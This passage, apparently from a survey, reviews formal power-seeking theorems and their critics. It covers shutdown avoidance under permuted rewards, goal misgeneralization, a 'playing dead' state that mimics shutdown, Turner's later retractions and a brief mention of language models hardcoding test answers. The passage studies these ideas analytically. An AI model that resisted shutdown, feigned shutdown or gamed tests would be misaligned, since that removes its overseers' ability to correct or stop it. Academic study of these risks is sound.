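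Turner and Tadepalli drew conclusions that went well beyond the game. A useful training algorithm can produce agents for many different tasks, so they expected better algorithms to be more retargetable. They predicted that once reinforcement learning is capable enough, it will produce agents that seek power in the real world under most reward settings. In 2022, they wrote that agents were not yet dangerous because they could not learn the necessary sequences of actions. A key part of their argument, which they labeled speculation, is that capable agents will pursue internal goals and that different reward functions will instill different goals. They compared changing the reward function to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities.

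But an algorithm that can train agents for many tasks may not be retargetable from accepting shutdown to avoiding it. Depending on the reward, it might produce agents that clean a room, write a program or play a game, but never one that interferes with its off switch. To apply the theorem to shutdown, one would need evidence that reward functions that produce compliant agents have permutations that produce resistant ones.

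Turner and Tadepalli also listed cases in which their results don't apply or aren't worrying. For example, people might want a robot mapmaker to prevent its own deactivation. Turner and Tadepalli didn't see how to extend the results to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe.

### Later uses

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) connects retargetability to a way of measuring how goal-directed a policy is. It suggests that a policy that is optimal for many reward functions tends to be retargetable over many permutations of a reward function. This uses the term more loosely than Turner and Tadepalli, who defined retargetability for the process that produces policies rather than for a single policy.

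*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites the theorem as one of several formal results on power-seeking. It draws conclusions from these results only for the settings that the proofs and gridworld measurements cover. Whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable is, in its view, an open empirical question.

The most direct extension restricts the set $\Theta$ to goals that are compatible with what the agent learned in training. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) made this extension in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. If the agent later enters a situation with entirely new states, permuting the rewards of those states leaves the goal compatible with training, so the restricted set still allows every permutation the theorem needs.

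## Krakovna and Kramár's argument about trained agents in new situations

Training can't cover every situation an agent will meet. If two reward functions agree about everything that happened in training, the training data can't show which of them the agent has learned, even if one favors accepting shutdown and the other favors avoiding it. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár ask what such an agent will probably do when it first gets that choice. They don't assume that the agent has learned the reward function its designers used.

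### Goals that fit the training data

The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training.

Krakovna and Kramár illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so a reward function for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end are both compatible with training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in a new situation.

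### Exchanging rewards the agent has never received

In the paper's shutdown setting, the trained agent is in an unseen state. One action shuts it down, which leads to an unseen terminal state that gives its reward once. The other actions lead to further unseen states. Some of these are *recurrent*, meaning that under some policy the agent is certain to keep returning to them. All rewards are zero or positive.

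Let $r_S$ be the reward for shutdown and $r_B$ the reward of a recurrent state B. Under a policy that goes to B and keeps returning, B's expected discounted visit count is

$$V_B = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = B)\Bigr].$$

If the agent can reach B in one step and stay there, this equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 at a discount rate of 0.9.

Proposition 3 concerns a reward function that makes shutdown optimal. If $V_B > 1$, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and B makes shutdown suboptimal. Before the exchange, shutdown paid at least as much as returning to B, so $r_S \ge V_B\, r_B \ge r_B$. Afterwards, returning to B yields at least $V_B\, r_S$ and shutdown yields only $r_B$:

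$$V_B\, r_S > r_S \ge r_B.$$

The one exception is a reward function that gives zero to every state the agent can reach, because exchanging zeros changes nothing.

The exchange doesn't affect the rewards from training, because the agent visited neither state during training. It works only if the discount rate is high enough. The agent receives the shutdown reward immediately but may receive B's reward later and only at intervals, so an agent that discounts future rewards heavily might still prefer shutdown after the exchange. As the discount rate approaches 1, the visit count of every recurrent state goes to infinity, so the exchange eventually works for all of them.

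By Theorem 2, if there are $n$ qualifying states, each compatible reward function that favors shutdown has $n$ compatible partners that favor avoiding it. This makes the choice retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, so in every orbit at most one compatible reward function in $n+1$ favors shutdown. With 99 qualifying states, the limit is 1%.

### A worked example

Suppose training involves a start state, a left room and a right room. The agent enters one room and the episode ends. The right room gives a reward of 1 and the other two states give 0. The agent has learned to go right. A reward function is compatible if it assigns more reward to the right room than to the left.

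After training, somebody places the agent at a junction it has never seen. It can shut down, or it can enter a loop that alternates between two new states, A and B, starting with A. Counted from the first step after the junction, the loop is worth

$$\frac{r_A + \gamma\, r_B}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

The table lists six compatible reward functions. All of them give the training states their original rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and they differ in how they assign 10, 7 and 0 to the unseen states.

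| Shutdown | A | B | Loop, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Best choice | Loop, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 9.3 | Shut down | 36.8 | Continue |
| 10 | 0 | 7 | 4.7 | Shut down | 33.2 | Continue |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 13.3 | Continue | 52.6 | Continue |
| 7 | 0 | 10 | 6.7 | Shut down | 47.4 | Continue |
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 18.0 | Continue | 85.8 | Continue |
| 0 | 7 | 10 | 16.0 | Continue | 84.2 | Continue |

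Any other compatible rewards for the training states would give the same six rows.

At a discount rate of 0.5, swapping the rewards of shutdown and B turns the second row into the fourth, but shutdown remains the best choice. B's visit count is 0.67 because the agent first gets there on the second step, and it exceeds 1 only at discount rates above about 0.62. A is therefore the only qualifying state at 0.5. The theorem then guarantees only that at least half of the six favor continuing, and exactly half do.

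At a discount factor of 0.9, both A and B qualify, so at most two of the six can favor shutdown, and with these rewards none does. With rewards of 10, 1 and 0, the loop would be worth 5.3 and 4.7 in the first two rows, so two of the six would favor shutdown.

### What the argument assumes

The theorem is about reward functions, so applying it to a trained agent requires assuming that the agent has learned a goal. Krakovna and Kramár describe a goal as a set of internal representations of favored and disfavored outcomes. For simplicity, they treat learning a goal as equivalent to learning a reward function.

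The agent must also pursue this goal well in the new situation. An agent that has learned to pursue coins may not know how to find them in an unfamiliar place. The paper's closing list of assumptions omits this requirement, but the argument needs it because Proposition 3 compares optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli had extended the theory to agents that choose badly, whereas this argument again assumes optimal behavior, this time for a reward function that nobody wrote down.

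Finally, the agent must be equally likely to have learned any of the compatible reward functions. Thorstad calls this assumption "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward" and notes that it needs a more careful definition when there are infinitely many reward functions, for example by allowing only rounded rewards within a limited range. A somewhat weaker assumption would be enough, namely that swapping the rewards of shutdown and a recurrent state doesn't change the reward function's probability.

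The mathematical assumptions matter too, especially that no reward is negative. If we subtract 11 from every reward in the example, shutdown becomes the best choice in all six rows at a discount rate of 0.9, because the loop now gives a negative reward at every step. The agent would still go right in training, since both rooms are one step away. So we can't tell from the training data whether the agent has learned the original rewards, which never favor shutdown at this discount rate, or the lowered ones, which always do.

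The result also depends on the agent receiving the shutdown reward only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that has shut down keeps receiving that state's reward forever. Suppose the three unseen rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the discount rate is 0.9. Shutdown is then the best choice in about 0.7% of cases if the agent receives its reward once, and in half of cases if the agent receives it forever. The exchange argument would work in Turner and colleagues' model only if the agent could stay at A or B instead of alternating between them.

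The new situation must also be cut off from the old one in both directions. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent can't get from the junction back to any training state, which they describe as a significant distributional shift. The proof also needs an assumption they don't list, that the agent can't get from any training state to the junction. If the start state had an unused door to the junction, a reward of 10 at A would make the door a better choice than the right room. Going right would no longer be optimal, so that reward function would not be compatible with training.

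Krakovna and Kramár presented their assumptions as simplifications. They wanted later work to relax some of them and to investigate how likely the assumptions are to hold.

### Which compatible goal does training pick?

Thorstad finds the equal-likelihood assumption implausible. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they have learned about theft and snakes. Under the assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have at most a 50% chance of leaving the albino snake alone, and each additional thing it could do with the snake would lower that chance. Thorstad argues that today's leading systems generalize much better than this, though not perfectly.

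Experiments with small agents support part of this criticism. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 108 agents to reach objects of a particular color and shape in mazes. They trained 12 agents on one goal and the other 96 on two goals, one after the other. They then offered every agent each possible pair of 24 objects 100 times. Some of these objects had a color or shape that no agent had seen in training.

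The agents' choices were fairly coherent. In 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. This supports the assumption that trained agents can act as if they had a goal in new situations. But the goals did not look like random draws from the goals compatible with training. Agents preferred objects that resembled the ones they had trained on, and shape usually mattered more than color. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Brown and Young fitted a model with 57 parameters, shared across 298 agents, that predicted an agent's preferences from its training history far better than random guessing. They used one network design and one training algorithm, with a single random seed per agent.

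Mathematical results on a simpler problem also show that training favors particular solutions. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) studies controllers that steer a system towards zero. Training covered only a few starting states, so infinitely many controllers were optimal for it. The states the system passed through during training determined which one policy gradient found. The controller did nothing before training, and it still did nothing afterward in directions the system had never entered.

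In a system built to pass through every direction, the same algorithm learned to handle starting states it had not trained on. With $D$ dimensions and $H$ steps per run, its excess cost from those states was at most

$$\frac{4(D-1)^2}{(H+D)^2}$$

of the excess cost of a controller that had learned nothing about them. That is about 10% for five dimensions and 20 steps. An agent that stumbles into shutdown early in training may likewise learn something from it, even if the finished policy never goes there.

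Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions, although *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes simplicity as only one of many likely biases. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) says that a preference for simplicity helps only if the right answer is simple.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, watched this happen in a gridworld where a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The network first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top-left region and picked up cheese on the way if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. In their idealized model of learning, a simpler policy wins until the number of episodes $n$ satisfies

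$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G},$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity between the two policies and $\Delta G$ is the difference in their average return. If $\Delta\lambda$ is 10 and $\Delta G$ is 0.1, the better policy takes over after about 650 episodes. If $\Delta G$ is 0.001, this takes about 117,000. A rare situation has little effect on average return, so an agent's behavior there may stay crude for a long time. Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relationship between their model and gradient descent is still unknown.

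The training objective also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent that approximately maximizes its average return can end up with an unintended goal. This can't happen if training approximately minimizes the agent's worst expected shortfall from the optimum across environments. In gridworld experiments, existing methods based on this second objective were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that minimizes the worst shortfall.

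This evidence makes the equal-likelihood assumption hard to defend, but it doesn't show that trained agents would accept shutdown. An agent that generalizes by pursuing coins wherever it sees them has a reason to avoid shutdown while any coins are left. An agent that obeyed many stop requests in training may well obey a new kind of stop request. We can't tell these cases apart without knowing what the training contained, and the theorem uses that information only to rule out reward functions incompatible with it.

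### When a safe agent stays safe

In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) considered small changes instead of a complete break with training. They asked whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also shut down in a similar one.

Their first result is about policies that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. They call some states safe, such as being shut down, and assume that the agent can't leave them. They call a setting safe if every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value reaches a safe state within $N$ steps on average, wherever it starts.

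To measure how similar two settings are, Gunter and colleagues use a *bisimulation metric*, which compares states by their rewards and by what can happen next:

$$d(s_1,s_2) = \max_a \Bigl\{ c_R\,\bigl|R_1(s_1,a) - R_2(s_2,a)\bigr| + c_T\, W_d\bigl(P_1(s_1,a),\, P_2(s_2,a)\bigr) \Bigr\}.$$

The weights $c_R$ and $c_T$ add up to 1. $W_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other, so the definition of $d$ refers to itself. For example, if two inescapable states have rewards that differ by 0.1, and $c_R = 0.1$ and $c_T = 0.9$, then $d = 0.01 + 0.9d$, so $d = 0.1$. The distance between two settings is the largest distance from any state in either setting to the closest state in the other.

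Gunter and colleagues proved that if a new setting is close enough to a safe one, and none of its unsafe states resembles shutdown too closely, then every policy within $\varepsilon/2$ of the optimum reaches a safe state within $N+1$ steps on average.

The result fails without that condition. Suppose the agent can enter a "playing dead" state that, under the metric, is almost identical to shutdown, but it has a 0.1% chance of leaving at each step. It would stay for 1,000 steps on average and then resume its activity. Gunter and colleagues describe this behavior as deceptive, but in the construction in their proof, every route to shutdown leads to the "playing dead" state instead. No policy could shut down there, so the example is closer to a faulty off switch than to deception by the agent.

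The theorem's definition of safety is also weak. An agent counts as safe even if it resists shutdown at first, as long as it gives in later. Any setting counts as safe if each step carries a small chance of accidental shutdown. Because the theorem requires a known reward function, it doesn't help with an agent that has learned an unintended goal. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge all these limits.

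Their second result uses no reward function and concerns one fixed policy, which could be a language model. Each state includes the model's internal representation of its input, and each action is a piece of text it can produce. Safety is now the probability that the agent eventually shuts down. The distance between two settings depends on how much the representations differ, how sensitive the policy is to those differences, and how much the transition probabilities differ.

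For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than the distance multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\left(1+\frac{1}{1-\lambda}\right)|S_{\text{safe}}|.$$

Here $|S_{\text{safe}}|$ is the number of safe states, and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach safety. If the agent has a 1% chance of shutting down at every step, $\lambda$ is 0.99, and with one safe state the multiplier is 10,100. To guarantee that the probability of shutdown falls by at most one percentage point, the distance would have to be below about one millionth. The distance adds up changes across all states, so slight changes across a language model's many possible inputs could exceed that limit.

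Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak to be useful in practice, and they suggest testing whether agents stay safe under larger changes than the theorems allow. They also expect the problem to get harder as models improve, because a more capable model is better at distinguishing tests from real use, so its internal representations of the two will differ more. Developers could at least measure that difference directly.

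## How Turner and others later judged the power-seeking theorems

Krakovna and Kramár applied the power-seeking theory to learned goals because a trained agent may not pursue the reward function its designers wrote. Early in the theory's development, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised this problem with Turner, along with a more basic objection to studying optimal policies. Turner disagreed at the time but later decided Ngo was right.

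### Ngo's objection to optimal policies

Ngo argued in an online exchange that thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided. If humans are judged by reproductive success, the optimal policy would be the best possible arrangement of neurons. A person with that brain would probably be born knowing a vast amount, which doesn't help predict what actual people do.

Turner replied that engineers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, but conceded that the proofs are for tabular methods, which nobody uses for serious applications. Ngo answered that almost none of the non-trivial convergence results hold for function approximation, so almost no interesting agent has such a guarantee. The convergence results described earlier largely support Ngo on this point.

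Ngo also thought that an optimal policy differs in kind from a skilled one. In Ngo's view, a table that lists the best action in every state is a cheat sheet, AIXI is brute-force search, and both look like intelligence only in very simple cases or in the infinite limit. Ngo compared them to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous list. Ngo also thought we can make useful predictions without knowing the optimum. Ngo knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but could still predict that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would not take over the world.

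Turner defended studying optimal policies as a simplification, like the spherical cow in the physicists' joke. He argued that it is better to start with a sphere and then add the differences that matter than to refuse to think about spheres. Ngo replied that some simplifications leave people understanding less than before. In his version of the analogy, the cow had infinite mass, so a model that seemed to predict it would roll downhill actually predicted that the hill would fall into a black hole.

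Turner accepted that some arguments from optimality fail in this way. Suppose some convoluted series of actions would make an agent all-powerful. Performing it would be optimal for most goals, but we can't conclude anything from this about an agent that doesn't know the series. Turner thought shutdown was different because its drawback is easy to see. For most reward functions, people can think of something better than being stuck in a single terminal state, so a superintelligent agent could too. Similarly, we can predict that Garry Kasparov won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves, even though we can't predict how he will open the game.

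Turner also suggested replacing the optimal policy with whatever policy a given learning algorithm $A$ produces. If $M$ is the environment without its rewards, the average return from state $s$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[V_R^{A(M,R)}(s,\gamma)\bigr].$$

This anticipates the later paper with Tadepalli, which also treats a training run as a function from reward functions to behavior.

Kasparov avoids checkmate because he is trying to win, and the Kasparov argument works only if the agent wants what we think it wants. Ngo's last two points challenged this assumption for trained agents. First, instrumental convergence is about how an agent pursues its learned goals after training. Second, those goals may be distributed very differently from reward functions. Gradient descent might easily produce networks that follow rules about how to act, but rarely produce ones that plan for outcomes.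 Training on almost any reward function would then give agents that score well and have no convergent instrumental goals.

Turner agreed that this mattered, but maintained that the theorems help us understand what a superintelligent agent won't do if it pursues the reward it was given. He conceded a lot by adding that condition, because one of the main disputes was whether agents pursue their reward.

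Turner later added a note to the exchange, calling Ngo "very right" and saying that not listening "was a serious error and made my work way less impactful."

### The 2021 interview

The 2021 paper did not reflect Ngo's doubts. Turner and colleagues expected the results to generalize, partly on the grounds that the field aims to bring learned policies closer to the optimum. They also wrote that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible."

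Turner was more cautious in a September 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, saying that the paper by itself should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world risk. It covers only optimal policies, and it assumes that the agent sees the full state. Turner knew of perhaps a handful of people whose views it had noticeably shifted, since most alignment researchers already believed the conclusion. He meant the work to show exactly why maximizing expected utility would go wrong, so that researchers could look for a step in the argument to break.

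Filan pointed out that optimality can hide the reason for seeking resources. In a classic example, an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible acquires a huge number of computers. But the optimal policy is to write down the correct digits, which requires no computers. Turner didn't think optimality itself was to blame, since agents that choose less well show similar tendencies. Part of the trouble in this example was that the theory can't represent an agent that reasons about its own thinking. But Turner acknowledged a related flaw in the definition of POWER, which implies that anyone can win the lottery because there is a policy that buys the winning ticket.

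The average-reward criterion can also give odd results. If every game of Pac-Man ended on the same screen regardless of score, an agent that cared only about long-run average reward would not necessarily tend to stay alive. Turner agreed with Filan that such an agent would be a poor model of a smart player, and suggested using a discount rate slightly below 1 instead.

They also discussed whether one agent's power comes at another's expense, as the paper had conjectured. Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, had a preliminary result for games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant. The players' total POWER is at least that constant, and equals it only if each player is responding optimally to the others. Two bad chess players can therefore both have the power to win, because each could beat the other's current strategy by playing perfectly. As they improve, their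 total POWER falls toward that constant. Filan objected that real life often doesn't work this way, since a new invention can give everyone more power. Turner had no formal result for that case, but expected an AI in a competitive world to gain much of its power by taking it from people.

Turner was already applying the theory to learned goals. He argued that if training produces an agent that compares plans by how well they serve some internal objective, then for most such objectives it will choose plans that gain power. He thought this could fail if the agent didn't know how to gain power, or if it chose actions by predicting whether a person would approve of them, without planning for outcomes. Filan suspected that the second case might not be a real exception, because people often approve of an action for what it achieves. Turner replied that people wouldn't recognize many power-seeking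 plans as good, and that their values would count against other such plans.

Near the end of the interview, Turner brought up the best case against the power-seeking argument. He imagined agents that learn to cooperate while training together on many tasks. They might develop a strong cooperative drive and narrow, reflex-like goals, reacting to the world much as a thermostat does. These agents resemble Ngo's rule-following networks. Turner did not find this counterargument very convincing in 2021.

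### Reward as a signal that changes the agent

Turner's views changed more sharply the following year. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward, in deep reinforcement learning, is a signal that changes the network. When an action brings a reward, the update strengthens the computations that led to that action. A robot rewarded for picking up trash becomes better at recognizing trash, approaching it and putting it away. It may come to care about trash, but the update doesn't automatically make it care about reward. Turner concluded that agents trained this way will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake, and that a reward function does not describe what the trained agent values.

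If this is right, we learn much less about trained agents by counting reward functions. The 2021 theorems show that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. To conclude that a trained agent will avoid shutdown, we must also assume that the agent pursues the reward function it was trained on. In the earlier two-action example, a learner that never tries action B gets the same updates whether the reward for B is 2 or 0. It therefore ends up with the same policy in both cases, even though B is optimal in the first and A in the second.

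When presenting the paper with Tadepalli, Turner wrote that the 2021 paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the target. The newer paper makes it less strongly, because it discusses utility functions and learned policies, and Turner had edited it after noticing the mistake. Turner also added disclaimers to the 2021 paper, which made it "at least passable in this regard." Turner was still proud of that paper, but now considered optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and had been reluctant to share the newer results for fear of encouraging misguided worries about utility maximization.

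By March 2024, Turner judged the theorems more harshly. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) estimated having misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. The essay mainly criticizes the argument that AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because so many possible goals would lead them to, but it also calls the two power-seeking papers "irrelevant counting arguments."

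In the essay, Turner withdraws the theorems as evidence of danger but does not claim that AI agents are safe. The essay is about language models that go through pretraining and light training from human feedback. It explicitly sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous, and so leaves open how those systems will behave. Turner remained worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large-scale projects, about states misusing AI, and about competitive pressure to automate decisions.

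### Did Turner concede too much?

Several critics thought Turner had overcorrected. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, gwern argued that reward *is* the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post calls for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms these are. Langlois and Everitt found that, in small agents, an evolution strategy adapted to a supervisor's overrides while Q-learning did not, which partly answers the question.

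The critics' clearest examples are algorithms that explicitly predict reward. Turner's 2024 essay had dismissed as nonsense Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal. One critic replied that Bostrom had in mind algorithms that learn to estimate future reward, such as a backgammon program that evaluates board positions. Even in PPO, the size of an update depends on an estimate of how an action affects total future reward, not just immediate reward. The critic saw these methods as successive attempts to maximize reward more consistently, and expected better attempts to follow. Another example was DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to improve its behavior.

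For example, suppose an agent that plans as it acts has learned that action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives a reward of 2. It compares the two predictions and picks B. If its prediction for A changes to 3, it switches to A at once. A policy that consists only of two action scores would keep choosing B until new trials changed the scores. It makes sense to say that the planner, unlike the other policy, aims for reward.

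The planner, however, aims for the reward it *predicts*. In a situation unlike any in training, its predictions may be wrong, and it will then pursue something its designers never rewarded. It may also miss good plans. So the critics are right that some agents aim for reward, but those agents' behavior may still not be optimal for the designers' reward function.

Ngo, whose objection Turner had come to accept, also found the 2022 essay too strong. Ngo had earlier undergone a similar change of mind and tried to explain it in *AGI safety from first principles*, but thought fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed. Ngo also objected to treating all reasoning that started from reward maximization as suspect. Another commenter expected more advanced models to be more likely to learn a goal very close to the reward, since that goal fits the training data best. Theorems about optimal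 policies can't confirm this prediction, because it is about how networks generalize.

The language models of 2025 became notorious for cheating on tasks, for example by writing the expected answers to a program's tests into the code. Many readers thought this refuted the 2022 essay. Turner disagreed, because a model can find an unintended way to pass a test without aiming for the reward signal. Turner defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

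Turner withdrew one argument from the 2022 essay, which was that an agent has not yet learned about reward early in training, when its goals are forming, and so is unlikely to make reward its main goal. A language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore have some tendency to seek reward, which training can strengthen. It may also learn the stereotype that smart AI systems seek reward, and then act accordingly. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

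### What Turner still defends

In the note to Ngo, Turner maintained that the theorems have interesting implications for "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology." An agent with such a utility function uses its own model of the world to imagine the outcomes of various plans, and picks a plan according to how much it values those outcomes. One can then use the theorems to count the ways of assigning values to the outcomes the agent imagines. The designers' reward function matters only through its effect on what the agent learned to value.

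This version avoids the objection that reward is not the target, and Turner and Tadepalli's extension means the planner need not be perfect. But someone must first show that a trained network plans this way. Turner has warned against assuming so just because researchers call everything trained with reinforcement learning an "agent," and prefers the neutral word "policy." Turner still leans towards the view that reinforcement learning gets a pretrained model to combine its abilities in pursuit of goals, but considers the evidence far from conclusive.

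The result also depends on which outcomes the network distinguishes. Suppose a planner can choose to be shut down or to finish any one of three jobs, and it recognizes these as four separate outcomes. If it assigns four different values to them, shutdown has the highest value in a quarter of the possible assignments. If its model treats the three jobs as a single outcome, "still running," the share rises to half. If it doesn't represent shutdown at all, its plans won't take the off switch into account.

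Turner's earlier reply about how states are defined doesn't help here, because it relied on engineers choosing the input and output formats. They don't choose the concepts a network uses for planning, so researchers would have to find those concepts inside the trained network before applying the theorems to it.

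## What counting reward functions can show about an actual system

Developers train a system on one reward function, and if the system develops its own values, it has one set of them. The power-seeking theorems are about what holds for most permutations of a reward function, so they are relevant to that system only if something connects its reward function or values to the other permutations. Philosophers have made this objection in detail, and some have tried to replace counting with a better method.

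### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that certain means, such as money or power, would help with many goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many intelligent agents would pursue those means. The third and strongest, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that these agents would pursue those means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

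Thorstad's first challenge is that the theorems support the claim that agents avoid shutdown, while the argument for existential risk needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He considers two ways to get from one to the other. The first is that an agent might take resources from people to keep its options open, but removing people could also reduce its options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The second is that the agent seeks POWER, but POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

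There is a gap, which Turner and colleagues acknowledged by calling the step to resource accumulation a conjecture. But Thorstad reads the shutdown result too narrowly. He takes it to support the claim that agents already pursuing catastrophic goals would resist being switched off. The theorem doesn't require catastrophic goals. It applies equally to an agent whose goals are slightly wrong, which people would also want to be able to switch off. So the result matters for ordinary control over AI systems even if it shows nothing about extinction.

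### Dreamland

For the second challenge, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. Once inside, the agent can move between any two states in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabeled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that entering tends to be optimal.

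In the eight-state environment, Dreamland doesn't need to be very large. Suppose the agent can also stay put in any Dreamland state, cares about average reward, and has an independent uniform reward for each state. The table shows how often each opening move is best:

| States in Dreamland | Enter Dreamland | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 23.5% | 29.4% | 47.1% |
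| 3 | 48.6% | 19.0% | 32.4% |
| 4 | 56.0% | 16.0% | 28.0% |

If Dreamland has three states, it contains a copy of either side, so it beats each side alone but not both together. If it has four, it has a counterpart for each of L1, L2, R1 and R2. In every orbit, at least as many reward functions then favor entering as favor staying out, whatever the distribution of rewards.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for the theorem's defenders. If they accept the result, engineers can remove the threat by giving agents a Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they have abandoned the counting argument. Giving the four states in the example the same reward brings the figure back down to 23.5%, but the theorem can't be restricted to reward functions that do this, because permuting such a function usually gives the states different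 rewards.

A defender can accept the count and still doubt the remedy. Turner's reply about how states are drawn implies that more reward functions do favor going to Dreamland if the agent really distinguishes the states there. But Dreamland has to offer at least as many states as are available outside. A sheep counter with 300 binary digits has more possible readings than there are atoms in the observable universe, but if the agent can run the same counter outside, it can combine each reading with many different states of the world, which makes the outside larger again.

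Dreamland may also fail for a simpler reason. A robot trained to deliver boxes has never received a reward for counting sheep, so it may not try to go to Dreamland, however many random reward functions favor going there. This is a good reply for people who worry about shutdown, but it relies on what training rewards rather than on counting reward functions. So Dreamland is a good objection to predicting behavior from the number of states, even though it is a poor safety measure.

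### Which values could the agent easily have had?

Thorstad's third challenge concerns an agent that values shutdown at 3, L1 and L2 at 2 each, R1 and R2 at 1 each, and the other three states at 0. He writes this as the vector (3,0,0,2,2,0,1,1). The agent shuts itself down. If shutdown and R2 swap values, it goes right, and if shutdown and L1 swap values, it goes left.

These eight values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For an agent that maximizes average reward, shutdown is strictly best in 321 of them, ties for best in 149 and is worse than some alternative in 1,210, so the agent would avoid shutdown in 72% of them. But the agent acts on the arrangement it actually has, and Thorstad calls the permutations "motivationally inert". The other arrangements would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them.

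Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. A slightly different upbringing would not plausibly have swapped the two numbers. If he could also blackmail or murder her, a crime would be the best option under three quarters of the permutations instead of half, but he would be no more likely to commit one.

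The count also ignores how strongly the agent prefers shutdown. If the agent valued shutdown at 30 instead of 3, shutdown would be strictly best in 303 arrangements instead of 321, so the count would barely change. But the value learned in training would then have to be off by more than 28 to change the agent's choice, instead of by just over 1.

Turner and colleagues had already conceded that designers don't pick reward functions at random, and argued that a good one may still be hard to specify. That may be true, but then their argument depends on that difficulty, which the theorem doesn't measure.

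A better reply argues from learned goals instead of permutations. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different reward functions would train different internal goals into an agent. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of the same critique, Thorstad objects that this claim goes well beyond their formal results and needs its own detailed argument. Experiments on goal misgeneralization provide part of that argument by showing that trained agents can acquire goals nobody intended. Krakovna and Kramár make another attempt with their set of training-compatible goals, but they again assume that all the candidates are equally likely.

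An argument from learned goals wouldn't need a claim about most reward functions. Suppose training gets the value of shutdown wrong by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and gets everything else right. An agent meant to value shutdown at 3 would then avoid it about 16% of the time, and one meant to value it at 30 would practically never avoid it. The argument should focus on the size of the error and the margin by which the agent is meant to prefer shutdown, though nobody knows either for a large model.

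Thorstad expects capable systems to make few catastrophic errors. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up research and cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand what people want, which many older arguments assumed they wouldn't. It is much weaker evidence about what a model will do when it acts as an agent and a harmful option would help it finish its task.

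### Gallow's random desires

The theorems don't show how likely different values are. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts with an explicit probability distribution over the desires of an imagined superintelligent agent called Sia. Each way the world might turn out gets a random number for how much Sia wants it. These numbers are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around the same mean. Sia then chooses whatever maximizes her expected utility.

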